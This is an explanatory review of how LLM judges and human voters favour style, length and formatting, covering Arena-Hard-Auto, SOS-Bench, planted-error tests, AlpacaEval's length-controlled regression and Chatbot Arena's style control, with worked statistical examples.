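In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark that developers were already using to advertise their models. It consists of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. For each question, a judge compares the model's answer with one from an early GPT-4 twice, once in each order, and gives each verdict on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A Bradley-Terry model, which turns many pairwise results into one strength score per competitor, then converts the 1,000 verdicts into an estimated win rate.

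Feuer and colleagues rewrote the judge's prompt so that it also asked which answer was better on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They then compared models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores. Averaged over four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the correlations with the overall score were:

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
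|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

They conclude that the judges, which were told to consider five criteria, implicitly gave them very unequal weights, with style and completeness weighted highest.

But a correlation across models doesn't reveal a weight. Suppose a judge computes

overall = 0.7 × safety + 0.3 × style,

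so that safety counts for more than twice as much as style. Suppose also that the two scores are unrelated, and that style varies four times as much between models as safety does. Safety then contributes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 to the spread of the overall scores and style contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The overall score correlates at 0.86 with style and at only 0.50 with safety. Most of the models in the study did in fact have nearly identical safety scores, so safety couldn't have explained much of the ranking however heavily the judges weighted it.

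The style score is also doubtful as a measure of style. The prompt told judges to mark down "unnecessary or long lists, generic introductions, and pat summaries". Magpie+DPO, a small fine-tune of Llama 3, scored highest overall, above GPT-4. Its sample answer opens with "What a fantastic idea!", consists almost entirely of lists and ends with "Good luck!". If style and overall scores were almost perfectly correlated, this model must have scored very well on style too. The judges were either applying their own taste in style or giving a high style score to whichever answer they liked.

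### When the criteria collapse into one

The second possibility resembles what psychologists call a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression affects every separate score. Feuer and colleagues found signs of it in 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain why many scores move together. The largest one was tied about equally to completeness (0.84), correctness (0.81) and style (0.81). A second, smaller one was tied mainly to correctness, so GPT-4o did separate correctness from the other two to some extent. Still, if the three scores mostly reflect one impression, we can't conclude from them that style outweighs correctness within it.

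*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the same benchmark, found the problem in other judges. It used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so they ranked the models in nearly the same order.

They also tested how well the five scores explain the overall verdict on a single comparison. Their simplest model is a weighted sum,

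verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + … + b₅ × style + error,

with the weights chosen to fit the judge's verdicts as closely as possible. For GPT-4o-mini, the sum accounted for 70% of the variation in verdicts. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it accounted for 52%, and for DeepSeek-R1-32B for between 7% and 26%, depending on whether the model reasoned first. Adding squares and products of the scores helped only slightly. After the conversion to a ranking of models, however, the five scores accounted for 99.8%.

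One score can't explain more than all five together, so style accounts for at most 70% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's individual verdicts, a correlation of at most 0.84. (The follow-up used a slightly different prompt, so this limit may not carry over exactly.) The 0.999 for style is higher because it describes averages over hundreds of verdicts, in which the differences between questions cancel out. The 99.8% is probably also inflated, since five scores can fit a ranking of about a dozen models quite closely whatever the judge does.

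Feuer, Tseng and colleagues interpret the unexplained variation as evidence that judges don't follow their own rubrics. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, part of the variation may come from a technical failure. In the runs without reasoning, the software couldn't extract between 13% and 17% of the model's scores from its replies and recorded them as "no preference".

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues tested whether separate prompts would have prevented the collapse by scoring correctness, conciseness and style in isolation. The scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of models stayed mostly the same. They take this to mean that the combined prompt didn't cause the collapse. I don't think the test is sensitive enough to tell, because the models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny system from 2022, to GPT-4, and almost any criterion would put those two in the same order.

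Ability is also a confounder here, because stronger models tend to produce answers that are more correct, more complete and better written. Even an ideal judge's scores for these qualities would therefore rise and fall together. Planted errors break that correlation. In Wu and Aji's data, where a correct answer could be badly written, separate prompts did change the ranking.

Halo effects are also common in people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, measured how much a rater's scores for different traits moved together after a statistical adjustment for the essay and the rater. On one set of essays, the median was 0.19 for LLM judges, against 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters. On a second set, the median was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. No LLM judge on either set had a stronger halo than the more affected of the two humans.

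Some newer judges also distinguish between criteria. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares scores for the coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance of summaries. Gemma 3 averaged 0.10 and Qwen 3.5 averaged 0.06 on a scale where 1 means that two criteria always get the same score. The judges separated the criteria about as sharply as experts did, while crowd workers gave nearly the same score on all four. These figures are hard to compare with the correlations above 0.93 on Arena-Hard-Auto, because the scale measures agreement, and two criteria whose scores rise and fall together at different levels can still get a low value.

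### One wrong sentence or a jeering tone throughout

Feuer and colleagues' other experiment avoids the problem with criterion scores by changing the answers. They altered all of Magpie+DPO's answers in one way at a time and had GPT-4o-mini judge each altered set again. The loss is the percentage by which Magpie+DPO's score fell.

| Change | Loss | A score of 40 would become |
|---|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% | 36.8 |
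| One wrong fact | 13% | 34.8 |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% | 14.8 |
| Sarcastic | 96% | 1.6 |

To create the wrong answers, the researchers changed one important fact by hand, for example by turning "always" into "never". GPT-4o-mini made the other changes, with instructions to keep the meaning. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges are harsh on unconventional style and lenient on major factual errors.

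However, the style changes are much larger than the factual ones. In the published example, which explains how to build a chatbot that reads data files, the wrong version reverses one piece of advice in a long answer, while the sarcastic version has a jibe in nearly every line. The model that wrote the sarcastic version was instructed to use a tone "as cynical, sarcastic, rude and jeering as possible" and to try to annoy the reader. Most people would mark down an assistant for this, even if its facts were right.

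The style changes also removed substance. The original answer suggests specific software libraries for one step, and the sarcastic version replaces them with a joke about endless options. The compressed version drops several examples and explanations, in line with its prompt's instruction to remove "helpful tips". So part of the 63% loss may be a fair penalty for missing information.

Counting altered words wouldn't make the comparison fair either. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that the size of an edit doesn't determine whether a verdict should change. A two-word edit can make a claim false, while a complete rewrite can leave it intact. A fairer experiment would need an outside standard, such as human ratings of the same altered answers, to establish how much each change should lower the score. Wu and Aji had their experts' judgments as a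 standard, and they varied the number and severity of the errors. Feuer and colleagues tested only one level of alteration and had no human ratings.

Their result for wrong facts is still worrying by itself. Every answer contained a planted error and the prompt listed correctness first, yet the model being judged kept 87% of its score. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may have missed many of the errors, or detected them and given them little weight. It was the only judge in the experiment, and it is a small model from 2024.

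### SOS-Bench and tests with known answers

If judges reward style, their rankings of models should differ from rankings based on tests with known answers. Feuer and colleagues compared the two for eight leading models. LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with known answers, correlated at 0.94 with each other. The LLM-judged Arena-Hard-Auto correlated at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, but at 0.81 with the human votes in Chatbot Arena.

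Eight models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, an observed value of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. The human votes also correlated only moderately with the two collections (0.65 and 0.68), so a weak correlation isn't unique to LLM judges.

To get a larger set of tests with answer keys, Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark"). It has 152,380 questions and gives separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety, which are used as proxies for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. About 85% of the questions concern safety. Only 740 test instruction following, so the scores for that category have margins of error of more than three points.

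The most informative results come from models before and after preference optimization, which trains a model to produce the kind of answer that won in earlier comparisons. The underlying model stays the same, so differences in its original ability can't explain the change.

| Model | Arena-Hard-Auto | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie, before | 18.0 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 |
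| Magpie, after | 40.8 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 |
| Tulu, before | 4.3 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 |
| Tulu, after | 12.4 | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 |

Both models more than doubled their Arena-Hard-Auto scores while losing some world knowledge. Their gains in instruction following were within the margin of error, and only Magpie became noticeably safer. Such a large improvement in a judge's ranking is therefore poor evidence that a model knows more or follows instructions better.

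Some of the increase may not have come from style. SOS-Bench mostly tests short or fixed answers, while Arena-Hard-Auto tests explanations, plans and code. A model could become much better at explaining what it knows without gaining any knowledge, and a good judge should reward that. Neither benchmark can distinguish this improvement from a more pleasing style.

### Planted errors with newer judges

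*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair test of errors against style. It uses questions with known answers in medicine, law, maths, science and logic. GPT-4o expanded each correct answer into three to five sentences and wrote a second answer with one planted flaw: a fabricated fact, a reversed inference, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. Each of the resulting 2,092 pairs also had a polished version and a version in which padding roughly doubled the length of the flawed answer. A judge passed the length test on a pair only if it chose the correct answer both with and without the padding.

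The seven judges included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all older than today's best models. Most scored above 90% on most of the tests. An error is easier to find in a handful of sentences than in a long Arena-Hard-Auto answer, which may partly explain why GPT-4o-mini was more lenient.

The judges differed much more on 245 hard pairs that at least one of them had got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 89.7% of these overall, and on the length test the best and worst judges were 74 points apart. That gap is somewhat inflated, because a weak judge's mistakes partly determined which pairs counted as hard. All the judges had trouble spotting missing qualifications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught only 59.2% of them, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 70.5%.

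Chen and colleagues found a larger weakness when they asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They measured two probabilities:

S = the chance that a verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't change it,

R = the chance that a verdict changes after an edit that should change it.

A judge that gives every answer a 7 has a perfect S and an R of zero, so it would pass any test that only checks for style bias. When the judges' thresholds were set to keep S at 0.90 or above, S averaged 0.945 and R averaged 0.319, meaning the judges mostly ignored harmless rewording but missed about two thirds of the edits that mattered. They were better at noticing edits that made a claim cover more cases ("in all basins" instead of "in this basin") than edits that only made it more confident. Wu and Aji tested much the same thing as R with planted errors in 2023, so Chen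 and colleagues' belief that nobody had measured R for judges before seems too strong.

Judges also miss small errors in formal mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests whether judges can recognize flawed proofs. When scoring proofs one at a time, Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 60% of wrong proofs that were verbose and 52% of those that differed only minimally from a correct proof. GPT-5.2 was right on 46% and 40%. Both models did worse on the minimally changed proofs, which suggests that missing errors was a bigger problem than favoring length.

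## AlpacaEval: estimating the verdict at equal length

Planting errors or padding answers requires editing text, which is impractical for a leaderboard where more than 120 models have each answered hundreds of questions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the judge's existing verdicts to estimate what the verdicts would have been if both answers in each pair had been equally long.

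AlpacaEval began as a tool for developing Alpaca, an early open chatbot, and uses 805 fairly simple English instructions. In AlpacaEval 2.0, the version that Dubois and colleagues corrected, GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023 writes the baseline answers and judges the comparisons. It sees the model's answer and the baseline in random order and names the better one in a single token. The software records the probability of each choice, so a close call might count as 0.6 of a win. The model's win rate is the average over all 805 instructions.

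The developers didn't correct for length at first because people, like the judge, tended to prefer longer answers. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, crowd workers chose the longer answer 64% of the time when the lengths clearly differed, and the original GPT-4 judge did so 68% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer matched the majority of the crowd workers on 62.2% of comparisons, while a single crowd worker matched the majority of the others on 65.7%. The developers suspect that these results partly reflect how they collected the votes.

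They changed their minds once AlpacaEval became a popular leaderboard, because a model could gain so much by writing more. Dubois and colleagues asked several models to "Answer with as much detail as possible", and then to be as concise as they could without leaving out necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo's usual answers are the baseline, so they score 50% by definition. Its detailed answers scored 64.3% and its concise ones 22.9%. Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7% to 24.4% when it gave more detail, ahead of the usual answers from Mixtral (18.3%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.8%).

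### The regression

Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression, a standard model for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For model m, baseline b and question x, it takes the form

P(m wins) = logistic(model term + length term + question term),

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A total of zero gives a probability of 50%, and a positive total gives more than that. The three terms are:

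- **Model:** θ_m − θ_b, the general advantage of the model's answers over the baseline's.
- **Length:** φ × tanh((length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / s), where s is the standard deviation of the length differences and φ is the strength of the length effect.
- **Question:** (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x, where γ_x describes how difficult question x is for the baseline and the ψ values allow difficulty to affect the two models differently.

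The tanh function turns any number into a value between −1 and 1. It is almost a straight line near zero and flattens out farther away, so the first hundred extra words matter much more than the fifth hundred.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each question from all the models together. They then estimate the other values separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the old scores. Fitting each model separately also means that φ depends on whether a given model does better on the questions where it writes more than usual relative to the baseline. A difference in ability between two models can't produce that pattern, but useful detail can, because a model may write more on the questions where it has more to say.

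The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predicted probabilities over the 805 questions when the length difference is set to zero, which removes the length term.

In an invented example, the model writes 300 words, the baseline writes 200, and s is 100 words. The model term is −0.4, the question term is 0.1 and φ is 1. The scaled length difference is then 1, and tanh(1) is about 0.76.

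- As written: logistic(−0.4 + 0.76 + 0.1) = logistic(0.46) ≈ 61%
- At equal length: logistic(−0.4 + 0 + 0.1) = logistic(−0.3) ≈ 43%

So the model probably wins with its longer answer but would probably lose at equal length. If it wrote 400 words instead, its chance of winning would be about 66%. The first hundred extra words add 18 percentage points and the second hundred add only 5.

The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if it scores 43% against another model, the other scores 57% against it.

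### Effects on the leaderboard

Each cell gives the raw win rate in percent, followed by the length-controlled one.

| Model | Concise answers | Usual answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
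| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

Dubois and colleagues measure sensitivity to these prompts by the standard deviation of a model's three scores relative to their size. The correction lowered this figure from 25% to 10% on average. It nearly removed the effect for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1's scores still spanned 12 percentage points, down from 15. When prompted for more detail, Claude 2.1 still scored as high as the June 2023 GPT-4 did with its usual answers. Some of the remaining difference may be fair, since asking for detail can add useful content.

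Most models write less than GPT-4 Turbo, whose answers average 2,049 characters, so the correction raised most of the leading models' scores. The June 2023 GPT-4, which averages 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A Mistral-based model from Snorkel, which averages 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Dubois and colleagues think some developers of open models may have been exploiting AlpacaEval's bias toward longer answers.

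The main evidence for the correction is that it brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two lists rank the models in the same order, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two simpler corrections helped less. Giving equal weight to cases where a model wrote more than the baseline and cases where it wrote less raised the correlation to 0.95, and dividing the win rate by a function of the average length difference raised it to 0.96.

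Chatbot Arena is an awkward standard for this purpose because its human voters also reward length and formatting, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) found. A ranking that matched theirs perfectly would still reflect some of that preference. The higher correlation suggests that GPT-4 Turbo rewarded length more than the voters did, but it doesn't imply that judges should give length no reward at all. A partial correction might have matched the votes even better.

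### A check with a known answer

GPT-4 Turbo's own answers provide a more direct test. If a prompt changes only their length, their length-controlled win rate against the baseline should stay at 50%. Hu and colleagues had the model answer the AlpacaEval questions in five length ranges. The baseline answers average 364 words.

| Requested length | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
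|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 words | 146 words | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 words | 355 words | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 words | 541 words | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 words | 708 words | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 words | 913 words | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The correction works fairly well up to about 700 words. The raw win rates in the first four rows differ by about 50 points and the corrected ones by about 10. But the longest answers get a corrected win rate of only 36.2%, even though the same model wrote the shorter ones. One likely reason is that few of the longest answers are close to the baseline's length, so the regression has little data to estimate the win rate at equal length.

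Dubois and colleagues found a similar weakness when they cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the regression attributed the losses to shortness and estimated a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. They therefore added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the estimate to 12.2%.

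### Length and information

Even an accurate estimate of the verdict at equal length may not be a good measure of quality, because removing the effect of length also removes credit for useful detail.

Hu and colleagues try to separate these effects by dividing an answer's quality into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability covers correctness, consistency and tone, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, estimated with a measure of entropy. Longer answers usually contain more information, but with diminishing returns. From the shortest length range in the table to the longest, the average length increased about sixfold, while the average entropy increased by only about a quarter.

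This explains why their tripled answers lost, and perhaps also why the raw win rate fell above 800 words. But Hu and colleagues vary desirability through prompts and don't measure it separately. When an answer with plenty of information loses, they can always attribute the loss to low desirability, so the formula is hard to prove wrong. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the information is useful or true. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) illustrates the danger for models that judge answers about images. Their accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of cases, but only slightly above chance when it was misleading in half.

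AdapAlpaca, Hu and colleagues' alternative to the regression, changes the baseline. It compares each model's answer with one from the same length range, taken from the five sets of GPT-4 Turbo answers. Hu and colleagues also had 25 people who work in technology or research judge the comparisons. The table shows some of the resulting win rates. The "quality prompt" asks for a detailed, relevant and logical answer.

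| Answers | People, usual baseline | Length-controlled estimate | People, matched baseline | GPT-4 Turbo, matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, quality prompt | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 25.7% | 7.2% | 6.1% |

Hu and colleagues criticize the length-controlled estimates for being far from the human votes in the first column. That comparison is unfair because the voters judged answers of unequal length, while the regression estimates a verdict at equal length. The votes with a matched baseline are a better test. Against those votes, the largest gap for GPT-4 Turbo shrinks from 24 points to about 10.

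The gap for Llama's concise answers is still 18 points, perhaps because the two methods estimate different things. The regression estimates how Llama would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's, while AdapAlpaca shortens the baseline's answers to match Llama's. A model could lose badly when both answers are short and do much better when both are longer. Llama's usual answers won 34.3% of the time against the usual baseline.

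AdapAlpaca has the advantage of comparing real answers, so it doesn't need to extrapolate. With length-matched baselines, GPT-4 Turbo's win rates were within 1.2 points of the human ones for all nine combinations of three models and three prompts. Length explained only part of the gain from preference optimization. For the 70B version of TÜLU 2, this training lengthened the average answer from 184 to 267 words and raised the win rate by 8.3 points. Against matched baselines, the gain was still 7.0 points.

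Neither method accounts for whether a model chose a sensible length. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a model wrote more than 500 words on whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the judge, preferred this answer, but people did not. With a baseline of similar length, people and the judge agreed on which answer was better, but both answers were too long, so the comparison no longer penalized the model for writing too much.

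### Does one correction suit newer judges?

AlpacaEval's official leaderboard dates from December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, but researchers still report its length-controlled win rates, as in *SP^2DPO* (2026). Newer benchmarks have similar options, such as Arena-Hard-v2, which can include length in its Bradley-Terry model. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), with GPT-4.1 as the main judge, this correction lowered one training method's score on hard prompts from 20.4 to 17.3. The method then led the next-best one by only 0.4 points, so a slightly larger or smaller correction could change which method comes first.

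The formula can work with other judges, but its coefficients have to be estimated from each judge's own verdicts. If a judge ignores length, φ should be close to zero and the correction should have little effect. If it penalizes padding, as the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested do, φ may be negative, and the correction would raise the scores of models that write more than the baseline. A length-controlled win rate based on GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts is therefore weak evidence of how another judge would treat the same answers.

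In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared 12 judges with human annotators, partly on 100 of AlpacaEval's English instructions. On their English data, GPT-4o-mini favoured the longer answer more often than people did by 14.5 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4 by 9.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.8, while GPT-5 favoured it 4.4 points less often than people. All four are older than today's best models. If the aim is to match human preferences, GPT-5 has no excess preference for length to correct in English. In Spanish, it favoured longer answers 12.4 points more often than people did, but that result comes from only 86 pairs.

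The excess also depended on the difference in length. For overall quality, judges and people favoured the longer answer about equally often when the lengths differed by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long, judges favoured it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. Mikhailov and colleagues didn't hold content fixed, so judges may have been responding partly to extra information in the longer answers. Only one annotator labelled each pair, and a second person then reviewed the label.

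Comparing judges with people avoids treating every preference for length as a fault. *Play Favorites* (2025) makes this comparison with a regression. Judges including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave longer answers higher scores, but the link practically disappeared once the regression included human scores for the same answers. The human raters therefore shared most of the judges' apparent preference for length, either because longer answers were better or because both had the same bias. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a study of spoken conversations, found a length bias of 17.3% in LLM judges and 12.9% in people. Removing only the judges' excess bias would make them more like human raters, but removing the whole effect, as AlpacaEval does, makes more sense when the aim is to stop models from raising their scores by writing more.

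A third option is to make the answers equally long before judging them, as Zarei and colleagues did with their summaries. Asking the models for a particular length wasn't enough, since only 7% of one model's first drafts and 60% of another's were within 10% of the target. Matching the lengths avoids the regression's assumptions, but it suits summaries better than open questions, where deciding how much to say is part of the task.

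Detailed grading criteria may reduce the need to correct for length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded answers against a rubric, and long answers did not get higher grades for their length.

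## Chatbot Arena: separating style from strength in human votes

Researchers often test LLM judges by how closely they match the human votes on Chatbot Arena, as Dubois and colleagues did with their length correction. The votes also matter for training. LMArena, which runs the site, noted in 2024 that developers optimize most language models with an LLM judge or reward model that approximates human preference.

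Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley and is now a company called Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor then votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The original paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), presents this as a way to collect fresh prompts that resemble real use. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the platform picks the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. Hiding the names keeps them from influencing voters, who can still be influenced by how the answers look.

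### From votes to scores

A simple win rate would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The Arena therefore uses a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a strength β and predicts

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B),

with the same logistic function as in AlpacaEval's correction. A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then rescales them to match the Elo ratings in Wu and Aji's experiment, so a lead of 100 points again means a 64% chance of winning. If A is 100 points ahead of B and B is 100 ahead of C, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if the two have never met.

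These strengths reflect everything that wins votes, including style. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, gives the example of a model that is accurate but terse and another that is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery answers in attractive markdown. The two could have the same score, the first because of its accuracy and the second because of its style.

### Style control

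In August 2024, LMSYS added four features to the regression: the length of the answer in tokens and its numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and lists. The formula becomes

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄),

where each z measures how the two answers differ on one feature and each γ is the strength of that feature's link with winning. A model's β now describes its strength when both answers have the same length and formatting.

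To calculate z, LMSYS divides the difference between the answers by their sum,

(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count),

and rescales the result so that its standard deviation is 1. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are then almost equal (0.02 before rescaling), while answers of 20 and 40 tokens are far apart (0.33), although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, but the Arena uses one set of style coefficients for all of them. Since each model also has its own β, the regression estimates these shared coefficients mainly from votes in which the difference in style was larger or smaller than usual for the two models. It also uses them to correct for the usual difference. This assumes that a model that usually writes long answers gains from length in the same way as a terse model that happens to write a long one.

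| Feature | Coefficient with all four features | Chance of winning with one standard deviation more | Coefficient without length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% | 0.056 |

The percentages apply to two equally strong models whose answers differ in only one feature. For length, the calculation is logistic(0.249) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)) ≈ 56.2%, equivalent to a lead of about 43 Arena points. If the standard deviation before rescaling were one third (an invented figure), model A's answer would have to be twice as long as model B's to get this advantage.

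Style control can remove the effect of length from an observed win rate. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and its answers are usually one standard deviation longer, with similar formatting. A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.405. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, so A should win about 54% of the time at equal length.

### Why the markdown coefficients grow without length

When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists more than tripled and the one for bold text almost tripled. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so a regression that can't see length attributes part of its effect to lists. In an ordinary linear regression the relationship would be exact:

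coefficient without length = coefficient with length + (length coefficient × extra length that accompanies the feature).

For lists, this gives 0.111 ≈ 0.031 + 0.249 × 0.32. An answer with one standard deviation more lists would therefore also tend to be about a third of a standard deviation longer. This is only an approximation because the Arena's regression is logistic. Leaving out markdown has much less effect on the length coefficient, which rises from 0.249 to 0.267.

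The coefficient for lists measures the association between lists and votes that remains after adjusting for the other variables in the regression, not how many votes a model would gain by adding a list. It could change again if LMSYS added another feature, such as the number of examples.

### Changes in rank

Before style control was applied, five models shared sixth place on the overall leaderboard, since the Arena allows ties when scores are too close to separate. With style control, they ranked between fourth and eighteenth.

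| Model | Original rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August 2024) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Style partly explains why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had puzzled many users. On difficult prompts, correcting for style moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second place to a tie for first and GPT-4o-mini from fourth to eleventh.

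Length has by far the largest coefficient, but GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus moved further when LMSYS corrected only for markdown. The size of a correction depends on both the coefficient and how unusual a model's style is, so even a weak effect can matter for a model that formats far more or less than its rivals. The markdown coefficients are also larger when length is left out, because they then include some of its effect.

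LMSYS cautions that the analysis is "still observational", so some unmeasured factor could affect both style and quality. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation of a reasoning problem, which makes an answer longer and may also make it better. In that case, the regression would attribute some of the benefit of good reasoning to length.

### Emojis and tone

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and the tone of the answers to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each chatbot's tone on a five-step scale from "very negative" to "very positive", and was told to ignore the subject of the conversation.

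| Feature | Coefficient with length and markdown | Coefficient without them |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |

Tone mattered much less than length, which had a coefficient of 0.238 in the same regression. Emojis made almost no difference once the regression included the other features, which is surprising given how often critics of the Arena mention them. They may still win votes as part of a cheerful, heavily formatted style.

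The raw win rates suggest a much larger effect of tone, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time. But these rates don't adjust for answer length or for which models wrote the answers, and a cheerful tone may simply have been more common in stronger models. Oddly, very negative answers also beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that some of these votes come from prompts like "Roast me", where the user wants a rude answer and tone is therefore part of following the instructions.

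Controlling for sentiment as well as style lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7. Chen and colleagues warn that this analysis is also observational, and that a positive tone might accompany better answers.

### The leaderboard in late 2026

The Arena's main text leaderboard has used style control by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). LLM Reference's score-tracking page, *Chatbot Arena*, also lists the style-controlled version as the default. In the version of 28 October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon is first, with 1,528 points. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control.

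In August 2025, Arena switched its search leaderboard from the default style-corrected scores to uncorrected ones, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It had found that style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it used the uncorrected scores while it studied the effects. Search answers often contain citations, for example, which the four style features don't count.

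The same regression can correct for other biases. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation, so the regression now includes a feature for each bias. These corrections are less controversial than style control because, for example, being on the left doesn't make an answer better.

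### Other voters, other coefficients

The data company Scale AI made similar corrections on its own leaderboard. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application in which users occasionally see a second answer from another model and choose the one they prefer. The company's Bradley-Terry regression adjusts for differences in length, markdown and loading time, and for which model the user was already talking to.

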